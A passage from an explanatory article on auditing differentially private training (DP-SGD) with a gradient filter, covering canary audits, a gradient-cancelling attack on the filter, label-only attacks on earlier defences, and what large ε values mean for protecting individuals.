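| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
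| Image unlike the rest of the data | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image unlike the rest of the data | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

The filter lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point in these six cases. In a separate test on shopping records at ε = 10, it lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 83.1%.

### Two readings of the gap

The final model from filtered DP-SGD may leak much less than the proof allows, because an example that the program drops early has less time to influence the model. Modi and colleagues tried to design a canary that would escape the filter. Their best attempts stayed in training for about 17 of the 100 epochs on average, compared with about six for canaries not designed to escape.

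The other reading is that the audits test the wrong examples. Auditors choose canaries that stand out, which are also the kind of examples the filter removes. A record that leaks without having a large gradient would pass both the filter and the audit. Modi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call for new tests.

Modi and colleagues showed that filtering can increase leakage, using an attack with inserted gradients. They added 500 canaries with gradients of size 1 and 600 with gradients of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group and exposed the second, which raised the measured ε for the whole group from 4.43 to 27.26. This does not contradict the proved ε of 10, which applies to one record. The attack requires knowledge of the filter's settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it with ordinary inputs.

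Earlier defences also give reason for doubt. HAMP, for example, hides how confident a model is in its predictions, but a later attack that used only the predicted labels identified 28.5% of the canaries in the training data, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The same attack identified only 0.95% of the canaries when used against Modi and colleagues' filter, but a different attack might do better.

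The number of models also limits what an audit can detect. An audit with 200 models of each kind will probably miss a disclosure that happens in one training run out of a thousand.

### What a large ε means for a user

A proved ε of 8 rules out very little when the adversary only has to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone took part in a drug trial, but this does not mean that the model leaks a lot. The audits suggest, but do not guarantee, that an adversary who sees only the final model will usually do much worse than the proof allows.

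The same ε can still give useful protection against guessing a long secret. If an adversary knows nothing about a person's nine-digit identity number, a guess has one chance in a billion of being right. With ε = 8 and a negligible δ, a model trained on that person's record could raise the chance to at most about one in 335,000. At ε = 20, the limit would be 49%. McKenna and colleagues note that even values of ε above 1,000 have protected against attacks that try to reconstruct whole records, although such results come from experiments or from assumptions about what the adversary knows.

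Two values of ε are comparable only if they apply to the same unit of privacy. An ε of 2 per sequence may protect a person less than an ε of 8 per user if that person's details appear in many sequences.
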